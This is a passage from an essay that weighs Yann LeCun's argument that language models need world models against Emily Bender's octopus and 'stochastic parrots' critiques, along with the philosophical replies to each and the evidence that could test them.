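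LeCun has reportedly classed o1 and o3 as something other than plain language models. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with a Google executive, he speaks more generally and names neither model. "There's no search in a pure LLM," he says. He describes systems as "no longer pure LLMs" when a language model produces many candidate answers and a second network picks the best.

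By this test, whether a model counts as a pure language model depends on how a company runs it. If a learned scorer chose among 1,000 attempts, o1 would not be one. But o1 achieved most of its improvement over GPT-4o on the AIME with a single attempt at each problem, without the kind of search LeCun describes, though o3 may have used such a search on the ARC puzzles. R1 is autoregressive by the definition LeCun gave in 2024, and so is o1 as OpenAI describes it.

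LeCun thinks an intelligent system should search for an answer in an abstract representation of the problem, and he calls choosing among written answers a very primitive form of search. This is an argument about the best design, but it doesn't explain why the primitive form has worked so well.

### World models

LeCun also argues that text contains too little information about the world. In the 2024 podcast he estimated that a language model trains on about 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. He estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours and, at 20 megabytes a second, has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, 50 times as much. In the September 2025 seminar, according to PPC Land, he put the figures at 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes for the child and 0.9 × 10¹⁴ for the text, which lowered the ratio from 50 to about 1.2.

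An argument that still holds after such a change probably never depended much on the numbers. Bytes are a crude measure because successive moments of vision are nearly identical, while people write down mostly what others don't already know. Fridman made a similar point to LeCun, suggesting that a model could work out from people's jokes that cups fall and break. LeCun replied that people don't write down what everyone learns as a baby. In the conversation with Manyika, he said that infants learn about gravity at around eight months, when they throw toys from their highchairs and watch them fall.

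What he wants instead is a world model, a system that predicts what will happen if it takes a given action. If $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$ and $a_t$ the action, the model computes

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

A system with a good $f$ can plan by imagining sequences of actions and choosing one that ends in the state it wants. It can do this in new situations, whereas LeCun says a language model needs training for every situation it may encounter.

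Learning $f$ from video is hard because nobody can list every possible next frame. A language model can give a probability to every possible next token, since its vocabulary is finite, but if a camera pans across a room, no system can predict the texture of the carpet that is about to appear. LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) therefore turns the video into an abstract description that leaves out unpredictable details, and predicts the next description instead of the next pixels. He compares this to the ideal gas law, which predicts the pressure of a gas and ignores the individual molecules. PPC Land reports that the prediction errors of his group's video model rose sharply when objects in a video broke the laws of physics. A higher error when a ball vanishes is some evidence of intuitive physics, but using that knowledge to load a dishwasher is much harder.

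LeCun confirmed on 18 November 2025 that he was leaving Meta after 12 years, as the company turned towards more powerful language models under a new AI chief (Fortune, 2025). He said that Silicon Valley was "completely hypnotized" by generative AI. He now chairs Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, which builds world models. He sees the language-model approach as essentially a dead end, according to a Brown University (2026) report on a talk there in April. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) describes him making the same case at a July conference.

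In Seoul in October, LeCun was more generous about what the models could already do. *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), on the Chinese technology site IT之家, relays a Korea Herald report in which he says the method does very well at coding and mathematics because they involve predictable sequences, while most real-world information is much harder to predict. In 2024 he had said of language models, "They can't really reason and they certainly can't plan", so he has narrowed the claim to the physical world. Predictability is a poor explanation for the success in mathematics, though. A finite set of symbols makes a model easier to train, but nobody could predict the proof of the Riemann hypothesis before Alpöge and Claude found it.

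LeCun's narrower claim can still be tested, using his own examples. Any 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, and a ten-year-old can clear the table and fill the dishwasher after being shown once. If a robot controlled mainly by a language model learned such tasks that quickly, it would be strong evidence against him. If only systems like AMI's did, he would have been right about what he cares about most. Leading models now train on images as well as text, so their results no longer test his claim about text alone, although he told Fridman that adding vision to a language model was basically a hack.

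The ARC-AGI-3 games are a partial test. A player must learn what each action does to the grid, which is the function $f$ for a small artificial world. GPT-6 Astra worked out compact rules for games it had not seen before. Mitchell doubted in March 2026 that language models had world models at all. LeCun has said that the reality a system learns from could be simulated, so the result should count as some evidence. But the games have finitely many cells and colours and no noise, so they are the kind of world where he would expect token prediction to do best.

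### Bender's octopus

LeCun thinks a different kind of training would let machines understand the world. Bender's argument starts from what words are. She and Alexander Koller, another computational linguist, presented it in a 2020 paper that Elizabeth Weil calls "the octopus paper" in a New York magazine profile.

Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A clever octopus that has never been on land taps the cable and learns which replies usually follow which messages. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the islanders. It handles small talk well, and when the other islander describes a catapult for throwing coconuts, it can get by with vague praise. Then she writes that a bear is attacking her and she has only some sticks, and asks what to do. The octopus can't help her, because it has never connected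 "bear" or "stick" with anything outside the cable.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a set of pairs $(x, i)$, where $x$ is an expression, such as a sentence, and $i$ is the intent the speaker uses it to communicate. Understanding a sentence means getting from $x$ to $i$. The octopus only ever receives $x$, and so does a system trained on text alone. More text only adds more expressions, so scale can't supply the missing intents. In slides for a medical audience, Bender makes the related point that babies need interaction to learn a language and don't pick it up from television or radio alone.

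"Stochastic parrots" comes from a 2021 paper that Bender wrote with Timnit Gebru and two others. The paper describes a language model's text as not grounded in an intent to communicate, or in any model of the world or of the reader's state of mind. Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, goes through the definition line by line and raises the objection that much of the training text is people sharing thoughts with a listener. He answers that the model gets the surface of those exchanges without the intent behind them: "a dog can go to church, but it cannot be Catholic". He finds the claim about the reader's state of mind the hardest to accept, because companies use human feedback to fit a model's text to an imagined reader.

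### Replies to the octopus

The original paper in effect predicted that language models would fail the bear question. Bender and Koller gave the question to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and its answers were useless. Current models give sensible advice. A defender can consistently reply that the octopus has now read thousands of pages about bears, and that its good advice still doesn't show that it knows what a bear is. But then the bear question no longer tests understanding, and the original story relied on the octopus visibly failing it.

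Many philosophers think that a word gets at least part of its meaning from its role in reasoning, including what follows from it and what would justify it. On this view, the relations among words are more than form. The best case is mathematics, where students learn an abstract term like "prime number" from a definition and practise using it in arguments. If a model can use the same definition to prove new theorems, it is hard to say which part of the meaning is missing. Bender could answer that the model still lacks the intent to communicate. This argument for models is much weaker for words like "bear" or "tickle", because people have experience of these things that no definition contains.

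A second reply draws on Hilary Putnam, who admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. "Elm" still meant elm when Putnam used it, because others in his community could tell the trees apart. A model's words might also refer to things through other speakers, whatever is going on inside it. Critics of this reply point out that Putnam intended to refer to elms, and that whether a model has such intentions is the question in dispute.

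The third reply is that the argument no longer applies to the leading systems. Bender and Koller allowed that a model might learn some meaning if its training connected words to something outside language. R1's training rewarded code for passing tests when a computer ran it, which connects the code to what it does. Other models train on pictures. Salvaggio is unimpressed by a model that can look up whether a train has left, because it receives the timetable as more text. But a person in an office also learns about the train from a screen, so the difference must lie in what the person already knows about trains.

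### What could count against Bender

When OpenAI released o1, its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that "Stochastic Parrots can fly so high". Cybernetic Forests' *A Critique of Pure LLM Reason* answered him with the 2021 stochastic parrots paper's argument that a conversation needs meaning on both sides. In November 2026 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson titled a blog post *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, and had to explain that he was being ironic to readers who thought he was insulting the models. Both jokes assume that a stochastic parrot should be bad at things, which is not part of the term's definition.

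Since 2025 Bender has put even less weight on what the models can do. *The AI Con*, her book with the sociologist Alex Hanna, is mainly about hype and how to resist it, according to the show notes of Techtonic's *Emily M. Bender and Alex Hanna, authors, “The AI Con”* (2025). The notes also link to a study of 25,000 workers in which people who used AI saved only 3% of their time. *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”* (Bender, 2026) concentrates on hidden labour, environmental costs and the habit of describing people as computers. *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (Bender and Inie, 2026) recommends describing software by what people use it for and avoiding metaphors of thought. Under that rule, "the model reasoned" is a bad description of how a model produced an olympiad proof, even if the proof is perfect.

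Ray and Guest (2026), in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, state the position most openly. They reject the idea that critics should update as the models improve, because they object to how the models work and who bears the burden. If they expected excellent scores from a system without understanding, then by the likelihood ratio they are right not to update, but they also can't cite the models' failures as evidence. According to WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us*, Bender thinks the systems don't reason and only put information together by probability. The 2026 proofs refute this if reasoning means reaching sound conclusions through valid steps, but not if it also requires understanding.

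A few of Bender's claims can be checked. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she argues that the term covers separate, purpose-built technologies, and that grouping them creates the illusion of one thing that learns flexibly. Chess programs and protein predictors are indeed separate technologies, but a single leading language model now translates, writes software, proves theorems and learns unfamiliar games. She also objects to treating a large variety of test tasks as proof of general understanding. That objection is fair, and Mitchell's studies give it some support.

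In her medical slides, Bender asks when synthetic text is safe, appropriate and desirable. Safety depends partly on error rates, which hospital trials can measure for particular uses. The claim that a language model's text is not grounded in any model of the reader can also be partly tested. Researchers could look inside a network for a representation of what the reader believes, change it, and see whether the network's explanation changes to match. If it does, that would count against the 2021 definition as written, although Bender could still deny that the model meant to tell the reader anything.
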